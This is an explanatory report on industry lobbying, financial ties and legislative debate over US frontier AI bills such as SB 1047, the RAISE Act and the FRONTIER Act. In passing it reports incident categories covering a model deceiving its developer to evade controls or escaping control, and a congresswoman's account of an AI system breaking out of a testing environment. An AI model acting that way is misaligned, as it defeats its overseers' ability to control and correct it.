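# Industry influence and conflicts of interest in legislative debate over AI regulation

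## The bills, the kinds of financial tie and the rules that govern them

Since 2024, legislators in Congress and several US states have written bills that place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI models). The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies hire lobbyists, some of them and their investors fund election campaigns, and some legislators own shares in them or their suppliers. Critics therefore often attribute a legislator's opposition to such a bill to financial influence. Supporters of the bills face the same accusation, since Anthropic and some wealthy donors want stronger rules.

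"Industry influence" can describe a senator who owns chip stocks, a House member who fears a hostile advertising campaign or a state legislator who hopes for a job at Google. Each has a financial tie to a company affected by AI regulation, but the ties work differently and appear differently in public records.

### What a frontier AI bill asks of developers

Most frontier bills set a threshold so that they cover only a few companies. The threshold is usually based on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, sets it at 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any company that has trained such a model, or started to, counts as a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion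 of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, and each tier adds duties.

The central duty is for a company to publish a safety plan, or framework, describing how it will test for catastrophic risks, protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, respond to incidents and decide whether to release a model. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

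Companies must also report safety incidents to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, these include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes her as saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

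Audit requirements are newer. Illinois enacted a frontier law, SB 315, in July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) described its annual independent audits in Capitol News Illinois as the first such requirement in the country. The Illinois auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company that sets itself weak standards can pass easily. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements for the plans. It would also require very large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. That judgment is far more open-ended than checking whether a company followed its own standards.

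AI bills also differ on liability. A law can punish a company for breaking a procedure, such as failing to publish a plan, or hold it liable for harm. The FRONTIER Act mostly punishes procedural violations, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order would face up to $10 million a day. California's SB 1047 of 2024 leaned toward liability for harm. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, and the state attorney general could have sued when a violation caused harm. The bill would also have required safety assessments, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described in *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law*.

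### The measures in dispute

| Measure | Date | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Introduced February 7, 2024 | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Final Senate vote September 13, 2025 | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Passed the legislature June 2025 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Sen. Andrew Gounardes (both D) | Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments to follow |
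| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | May to July 2025 | House Republicans, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order against state AI laws | December 2025 | President Donald Trump | Signed; directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court |
| Great American AI Act | June 4, 2026 | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
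| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Referred to two House committees; Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, 2026 |

California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anyone who looked for the influence of money only in the roll calls would miss his decision. Newsom then convened a working group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with a light-touch approach built on transparency. The Senate gave it final approval by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

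In Sacramento, "sponsor" can also mean an outside group that brings a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it. The official analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three such groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Organized interests with their own funders therefore also supported the bill.

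Unlike the state measures, most of the federal ones involve preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which makes it harder to tally who is "for" regulation. The 2025 moratorium would have barred state AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. The Great American AI Act paired federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called this bar narrower than the moratorium. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy still found the draft inadequate, and a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

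The FRONTIER Act also combines federal rules with limits on state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties of their own on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their laws protecting minors. A member who votes for the bill votes both for the first binding federal rules on frontier models and against letting states write stricter ones, and a company could want the bill for either reason.

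### Kinds of financial tie

Personal shares are the tie most people have in mind, since a vote could change the legislator's own wealth. That link is weaker than it appears for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2024 or 2025. A legislator's stake in frontier AI was usually through shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or the chipmaker Nvidia, all of which also earn money from many other products. It is also unclear whether a given holding would give a legislator reason to support or oppose a bill. A costly safety rule might raise Alphabet's costs as a developer but help it compete against a rival with less money.

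Campaign donations go to a candidate's committee. The candidate may not spend them on personal expenses, but they improve the candidate's chance of keeping the seat. Federal law caps these donations and forbids corporations to give their own funds to candidates, although a company can run a political action committee that collects money from its staff and shareholders.

Those caps do not apply to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their spending with them. Two networks of such groups have formed around AI. Leading the Future wants few rules and a single national standard, while Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants binding safety rules. Their spending can influence legislators through fear as well as gratitude. According to the news article *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws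 from defense bill*, Leading the Future made Bores, the RAISE Act's author, its main target and planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against his run for Congress. That could make other legislators wary of supporting AI regulation, even if they never receive or lose any money themselves.

Lobbying doesn't have to involve giving a lawmaker money. Companies pay people to explain issues, argue positions and propose wording. This can help a legislator who has a small staff and a technical bill, but it also gives the companies a chance to shape the bill. Paid travel is a small item by value, and a trip to a conference or company campus mostly gives the company hours of the lawmaker's attention. Moves between government and industry, known as the "revolving door", are the hardest tie to observe. A former industry employee brings friendships and habits of thought, and a future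 one may have no written agreement yet when the vote takes place.

Jobs in the district should be treated separately from other ties. A legislator who protects a large local employer is representing constituents, which is part of a legislator's work, even when the result pleases the employer's shareholders. The tie also does not determine how a legislator votes. Wiener, for example, wrote both California bills and represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

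### Conflict, appearance, bribery and capture

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway their judgment, whether or not it does. A legislator who owns Microsoft shares and votes on a bill that binds Microsoft has a conflict even if the vote is sincere or costs the legislator money. The appearance of a conflict depends on what a reasonable outsider would suspect, so it can exist without a real conflict, as when the shares belong to the legislator's cousin. Appearances also matter in law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted both corruption and the appearance of corruption as reasons to limit campaign donations.

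Bribery requires that something of value be corruptly given or sought in return for influence over an official act. Prosecutors must prove more when the alleged payoff is a campaign donation. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), an extortion case, the Supreme Court required them to show an explicit promise. Donating to a legislator because of the legislator's known views is legal, but it can look like bribery to an outsider.

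Regulatory capture, a term that describes the rules rather than any one person, means that rules or rule-makers come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement in 1971, quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026): "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson takes the mechanism from the economist Mancur Olson. When a rule is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, the companies will push hard for it and the public will put up little opposition. Dickinson applies this to technology law and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

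Industry can capture a bill even when no legislator has a financial conflict of interest. Legislators who own no shares could pass a captured bill because the only experts they heard from worked for three companies. A legislator with a large portfolio, meanwhile, may vote for a good law. One person's shareholdings are therefore weak evidence of whose interests a statute serves. It is also hard to infer anyone's motives from a statute's wording.

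### What lawmakers must disclose, and when they must step aside

Congress relies on disclosure to address its members' financial conflicts of interest. Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, members file a yearly statement of their income, property, debts and outside positions. The statement must include any agreement about a job after they leave government, but not a mere hope of one. The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires members to report any purchase or sale of securities above $1,000 within 45 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2025). The act also confirmed that insider-trading law applies to members.

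These reports give values in broad bands, such as $1,001 to $15,000 or $1 million to $5 million, so a reader cannot tell a $1 million stake from one worth nearly $5 million. Trades in diversified funds are exempt from the 45-day reports, even when a few technology companies dominate the fund.

The rules require little beyond disclosure. Members of Congress do not have to sell any assets when they take office. Senators may vote on matters that generally affect their own finances. An old House rule bars members from voting on a question in which they have a direct financial interest, but each member decides whether the rule applies. The House Ethics Manual defends this lenient approach on the ground that members should not "be expected to fully strip themselves of worldly goods". The argument is that members vote on the entire economy, so almost any asset will conflict with something, and that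 a legislator without investments might lose touch with constituents' interests. The first point is hard to dispute, but it fits less well when a bill binds only a few companies, as frontier AI bills do.

According to the Congressional Research Service, certain Senate committee employees must sell substantial holdings that their committee's work may directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee approves another arrangement. Senators, including the committee's chair, are not subject to this requirement.

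A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars executive officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. An official with AI shares can sell them, stay out of the matter (recusal) or seek a waiver under section 208(b). The statute does not cover the president or vice president. It therefore did not apply to the president when he issued the December 2025 order on state AI laws, though it did apply to the advisers who worked on the order.

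### What lobbying and election filings leave out

Quarterly federal lobbying reports list the client, the issues, often the bill numbers, and a dollar total rounded to the nearest $10,000. That total covers everything the client lobbied on, so a company that worked on chip exports, copyright and preemption reports a single sum for all three. Filers do not have to name the members of Congress whom lobbyists met or say which side the client took. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying does not have to register as that client's lobbyist.

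Super PACs must name donors who give more than $200 in a year and report large advertising purchases within a day or two. But the named donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. Filings also identify the candidate the money supported or opposed, without giving a reason for the spending. A group trying to influence AI policy can attack a candidate over immigration or taxes, and its filing would not show that AI policy was the motive.

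Legislators in California and New York file annual statements of their investments, again in bands, but neither state requires anything like the 45-day trading reports that Congress does. Both states let corporations give directly to candidates, which federal law forbids in federal races. New York limits each corporation to $5,000 a year in total, while California sets a limit per candidate and per election. California, unlike New York, bars registered lobbyists from donating to the officials they lobby. New York's lobbying reports reveal more than California's, since lobbyists file every two months and must list the offices they contacted. California's reports are quarterly and identify the bills but not the legislators contacted.

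The governors of California and New York also act on different timetables. A California governor receives a finished text and can only sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Newsom had SB 1047 for a month and SB 53 for about two weeks. In New York, the governor can negotiate a chapter amendment, a change that the legislature agrees to enact after the bill is signed. The RAISE Act was signed about six months after it passed, so lobbyists could keep seeking changes to the text long after legislators had cast their recorded votes.

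## The case that industry money shapes AI law

Watchdog groups argue that AI companies can influence legislation without bribing anyone. Their main argument is that companies with a great deal to gain pay people to talk to lawmakers, while most people who would benefit from stricter rules can't afford to. The groups include Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization; the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies; and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which investigates misconduct in the federal government. Sludge, a news site that covers money in politics, has supplied much of the reporting. Some legislators who wrote AI bills share the groups' view. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

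### From a company's stake to a lawmaker's opinion

The argument starts with how much a few companies stand to gain or lose. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A single government decision can be worth far more than a company's lobbying budget. US export rules, for example, have cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in chip sales to China. The newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's yearly lobbying budget at $4.9 million, about a ten-thousandth of that sum. The lost profits would be smaller than the lost sales, but even a small chance of changing the policy would justify the expense.

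The public's stake in AI regulation is spread over hundreds of millions of people. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 97% of more than 3,100 adults supported regulating AI, but few people will call their representative about audit requirements for frontier developers. Advocacy groups try to represent the public, with much smaller budgets than industry has. Truthout found that in national security AI, a major defense firm may report spending millions of dollars a year on lobbying, while groups working on AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures or less.

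Olson's account of concentrated interests would predict industry influence on laws about steel or sugar too. Dickinson argues that AI is more exposed to this influence than most industries because the technology changes quickly and the companies know far more about it than the government does. Lawmakers who realize how little they understand look for experts, and many of the experts work for the companies. Lobbyists can then present their meetings as education. Moore reports that academics told the Associated Press this gives lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups.

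On this account, a legislator hears the industry's side first and most often, and may come to believe it. The argument is strong because it doesn't require a corrupt motive, but that also makes it hard to test. A legislator whom lobbyists persuaded will give the same speeches and cast the same votes as one who reached the same view alone.

Critics also disagree about what a captured AI policy would look like. Public Citizen mainly fears that lobbyists will prevent binding rules. Mike Tanglis, one of its research directors, told Moore that the country was heading for a situation where "corporate executives and their hired lobbyists will decide how to implement safety protocols". Dickinson worries about nearly the opposite, that rushing to regulate will produce captured rules. Concern about industry influence can therefore support either regulating or holding back, so evidence of heavy lobbying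 can't show whether a given bill is too weak or should not exist.

### Lobbying money and headcounts

Lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

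The total is less certain than the trend. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. The two sources may treat outside lobbying firms differently. A company with its own lobbyists includes outside firms' fees in its reported total, so adding those firms' reports to that total counts the fees twice.

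Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year before, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $7.1 million in that quarter and $5.9 million in the third, the latter being the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

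Some industry money supports AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, claims in POGO's report that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic, the biggest spender among the AI startups, helps pay for Public First's campaign for stronger rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity among the subjects Anthropic lobbies on. POGO also notes that some companies favor more oversight. Federal lobbying reports omit the client's position, so nobody can divide the totals into money for and against a bill.

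Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, compared with 11% in 2022.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. By that measure, AI lobbying grew from 1,672 pairings in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy organizations and other noncorporate clients accounted for the rest. The table lists some of the largest employers of lobbyists.

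| Client | Lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025 |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 45 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 42 |
| Netflix | 30 |
| American Hospital Association | 28 |
| Nvidia | 28 |

To produce these numbers, Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centers or autonomous vehicles. A lobbyist who spent the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI once counts as an AI lobbyist. The search also missed anyone who lobbied for data centers under a phrase such as "energy infrastructure". The count is a decent estimate of how many lobbyists now deal with AI in some way, but a poor estimate of how many are working on frontier safety bills.

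The 82% figure is good evidence that Congress hears mostly from business, but it also combines clients who want different things, so it doesn't show that Congress hears one message. Software companies account for less than a third of the corporate lobbying. Hospitals care about the AI they buy, and a film company may want stronger copyright protection against AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that frontier bills most directly target, are not among the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists that Tanglis and O'Grady list.

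Tanglis and O'Grady go further and write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data can't show this. Lobbying grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but so did the number of bills a company might want to stop or change. POGO cites a tally of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Companies hire lobbyists when legislation threatens them, so lobbying and legislation would rise together even if lobbyists achieved nothing. And in 2025, with more AI lobbyists at work than ever, the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws.

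Lobbying reports could also understate the industry's influence, because the totals above exclude super PAC money and gifts such as company donations to President Trump's White House ballroom. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that these may achieve more than traditional lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy.

### The Austin trip

In May 2026, a technology industry nonprofit called the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Shaw (2026) reported the trip in the Sludge article *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The institute's parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade association that employed 45 AI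 lobbyists in 2025. House rules generally bar organizations that employ lobbyists from paying for trips longer than about a day, but a separate nonprofit with no lobbyists of its own can sponsor a longer one.

The guests were well placed to affect AI legislation. They included an aide to Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, who counts votes for the Republican leadership, and senior counsels on the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI. The legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went.

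On June 4, four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The trade association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised it and said he looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms consumers are experiencing". Shaw presents the draft as the latest step in a years-long industry campaign for a federal standard that overrides state rules.

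The four-day gap is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because nobody writes 269 pages of federal legislation in four days. Staff and the House's own drafting lawyers usually need months, and the sponsors have to agree on the difficult parts before the wording is final. Most of the text must have existed before the Austin trip. The trip could still have led to a last-minute change in a definition or an exemption, and even a small change can matter a lot to a company. Showing that it did would require the versions from before and after the trip, or messages in which an aide passed on a company's request.

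The legislative directors for Lieu and Foushee both went on the trip, but the two members later helped lead the House Democratic commission that found the draft inadequate. That also doesn't fit a simple account of industry buying influence.

The trip is much better evidence of unequal access. Committee lawyers who will advise on a bill for months spent three days with companies that want particular things from it. The companies probably benefit less in that week's draft than in later stages, when an aide with a technical question remembers whom to call. A group that campaigns for stricter rules could host its own trip, but it would need a sponsor with money and something to show the visitors.

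Sludge has also reported that a group called the Innovative Future Collective pays for House and Senate staff to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. The group includes many corporate lobbyists, among them lobbyists for OpenAI and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments.

### Evidence from interviews and public comments

Spending totals and travel records show contact between companies and lawmakers, but not what the contact achieved. In a 2026 talk, *Behind closed doors*, the political scientist Alex Garlick noted that researchers have linked lobbying to important policy outcomes but "know little about how [interest groups] influence legislation".

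Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about whether and how the industry tries to capture it. The experts worried most about three results: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. The channel they named most often was agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers think about. Advocacy, including lobbying, came next, followed by academic capture, in which companies fund or employ researchers who might otherwise criticize them, and information management, in which companies control what policymakers learn. Some experts also mentioned the media and officials' deference to high-status people in the industry.

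The channel interviewees mentioned most often leaves little trace. A company that persuades Congress to worry about competition with China instead of liability doesn't need to ask for an amendment. But 17 interviews can't establish how common or effective any of this is. Wei and colleagues chose people for their expertise rather than at random, and the number who mention a channel measures how readily it comes to mind, not how much it changes laws. People who study AI policy may also have picked up the same worries from one another. The interviews took place before the Leading the Future and Public First networks existed, so they are no guide to the effect of election spending in 2026.

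Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of the information argument using 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to federal agencies in 40 proceedings on AI. If companies win by flooding officials with technical material, which scholars call "information capture", their comments should contain more of it. But for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

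This is a real problem for the simplest version of the argument, in which companies dominate every channel through superior knowledge, but a smaller one for the version watchdogs usually defend. Anyone can send a comment to an agency or read what others sent, but the public can't join a private briefing or a dinner in Austin, or see what was said there. Citation counts also don't show whose comments officials acted on. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules. A company might cite few sources because it expects its name and its lawyers to influence officials more than citations would. All of this evidence concerns agencies, which must consider the comments they receive before issuing a final rule, while Congress has no such duty.

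### "Bought", "conflicted" and "out of touch"

Critics often move from this general case to a charge against particular politicians. The harshest version is that someone has bought the politician. Campaign Legal Center writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". In a Public Citizen (2025) statement, the group's co-president Robert Weissman called President Trump the technology industry's "water boy" and described the industry's political spending as bringing a "massive return on investment".

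Calling a politician "bought" implies an exchange in which the politician acted differently because of the money. Proving a crime would take something like the explicit promise that *McCormick* requires for campaign donations. Even a political charge needs more than a donation followed by a friendly vote, because donors give to people who already agree with them. A change of position soon after the money arrived would be stronger evidence, especially if the legislator's party, district and earlier statements all made that change unlikely. Private messages would be stronger still. The lobbying totals and the Austin trip provide no such evidence about any named legislator.

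The charge that a legislator is conflicted is much easier to prove than the charge that the legislator was bought. It requires a financial tie, such as shares in an affected company, and a bill that could change the value of that tie. Public records are often enough to show both. The charge is also weaker than it sounds, since it leaves open whether the tie influenced the legislator. Critics sometimes prove the first charge and then write as if they had proved the second. They still need evidence that legislators with such ties behave differently from similar colleagues without them.

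Critics who call a legislator "out of touch" are accusing them of listening to executives and lobbyists instead of the people they represent. The legislator may have no tie to the industry. Eileen O'Grady, co-author of the Public Citizen count, told Moore that Congress "must respond to calls from their constituents—not corporate lobbyists". Branch (2025) told a House committee that the choice is whether AI will serve the public or "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors". This version of the criticism fits the access argument best because it concerns whom legislators hear from rather than what they earn.

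Proving that industry money shapes AI law requires a record of meetings, which federal lobbying reports do not provide, and evidence of what constituents want from the particular bill. The 97% in Gallup's poll who support regulating AI must include people who would be content with a label on chatbots and people who would ban large models altogether, so the figure can't show that a vote against SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act defied the public. A gap between a legislator's position and the polls also does not prove that lobbyists caused it.

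None of the three words quite describes a legislator who decides not to sponsor a safety bill for fear of a campaign like the one against Alex Bores. Industry money would still have affected the law, but there would be no bill to examine, and only the legislator could explain why.

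## The case that lawmakers resist these bills on their merits

Legislators may oppose AI bills because they think the bills are bad, a simpler explanation than the watchdogs'. This is hard to test because nobody can observe a motive. But when legislators give detailed reasons, anyone can check whether those reasons fit the bill's text and whether people with no money at stake have given the same ones.

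The best-documented case is from August 2024, when California Democrats in Congress tried to stop SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Scott Wiener on August 7. On August 15 she asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, joined by Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" (TechCrunch, *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*).

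Members of Congress seldom comment on state bills. Party loyalty doesn't explain the letters, because these members were opposing a fellow Democrat's bill in a legislature their party controlled.

### What the members objected to

Lofgren first objected that the bill relied on tests nobody had developed yet. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that "does not yet exist". Without standard tests, she argued, a developer could not say with confidence whether its model could cause the "critical harm" that triggered liability.

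Wiener, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), answered that NIST had published a detailed draft in July. The largest developers had also promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would do this kind of testing. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for complete standards. Lofgren was right that a draft isn't a standard, but companies that had volunteered to run the tests had little basis for calling them impossible once a law required them.

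Lofgren also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and thought the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the eight members called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Wiener replied that he was worried about engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had named biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He also listed nine other California bills on the harms Lofgren said he ignored. He said Congress often packs a subject into one large bill, while California's legislature takes up proposals one at a time.

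The claim that the evidence was thin is harder to defend now, given incidents like the escape from a testing environment that Rep. Houchin described in July 2026, but Lofgren could still have believed it in 2024. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) cited an October 2023 hearing at which the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, had testified. In their view, her testimony contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. So at least one source of their doubts was hostile to the industry, and she testified about four months before Wiener introduced the bill.

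The members' objection about open models was more technical. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and modify them. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable if someone else modified such a model and caused a disaster. Developers would then keep their models private, she argued, and the startups and universities that depend on free models would lose them. She also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could switch off.

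Wiener said the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession. He had also amended the bill so that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would take over responsibility for it. But the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, and removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million. His reply was therefore weaker on the open-model objection than on the others.

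It also had the most support outside the large companies. Mozilla (2024), which develops the Firefox browser and describes itself as a strong proponent of effective AI regulation, wrote that the bill needed changes to its basic structure to avoid significantly harming open-source developers. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warning of a "death knell" for academic AI. Li had some stake in the outcome, since she was building a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill.

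Lofgren and Eshoo argued for leaving the subject to Congress because a state law would not work. If California discouraged the release of an open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, sometimes over intense industry opposition, so they did not oppose all state regulation of business.

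Wiener answered that, apart from a TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, asked the members who had opposed SB 1047 to lead on national legislation. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group suggested starting with the parts of the bill they had praised. Two years later Congress still had not enacted a frontier AI law, as Wiener had predicted. That is weak evidence of whether the members were sincere, because Democrats were in the minority in both chambers from January 2025, and Eshoo and Cárdenas had retired.

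On the economy, Lofgren feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had just withheld a model from the European Union. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and been wrong. Moving would not exempt a company, because the duties applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the text did not tie the duties to doing business in the state. Neither Lofgren nor Wiener estimated how many companies or jobs were at stake.

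### The same arguments from companies

The industry's own campaign had already made many of these points. A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said the eight members' arguments "appear to echo" those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* went further, reporting that the technology's proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to their side.

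Several companies and trade groups had put their case in writing. A coalition of eight trade associations led by CalChamber (2024) wrote to a state senate committee in March. Meta wrote to Wiener in June, and Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter at length. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on August 2, and OpenAI (2024) on August 21. Another coalition sent the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (NetChoice, 2024) the same month. The table compares these letters with the lawmakers' statements, all from 2024.

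| Argument | Lawmakers | Companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards are not ready | Lofgren, Aug. 7; eight members, Aug. 15 | CalChamber coalition, March 26; Meta, June; Andreessen Horowitz, Aug. 2 |
| Developers would stop releasing open models | Lofgren, Aug. 7; eight members, Aug. 15 | CalChamber coalition, March 26; Meta, June; Andreessen Horowitz, Aug. 2 |
| Startups would suffer | Lofgren, Aug. 7; Lofgren and Eshoo, Aug. 19 | Meta, June; Andreessen Horowitz, Aug. 2 |
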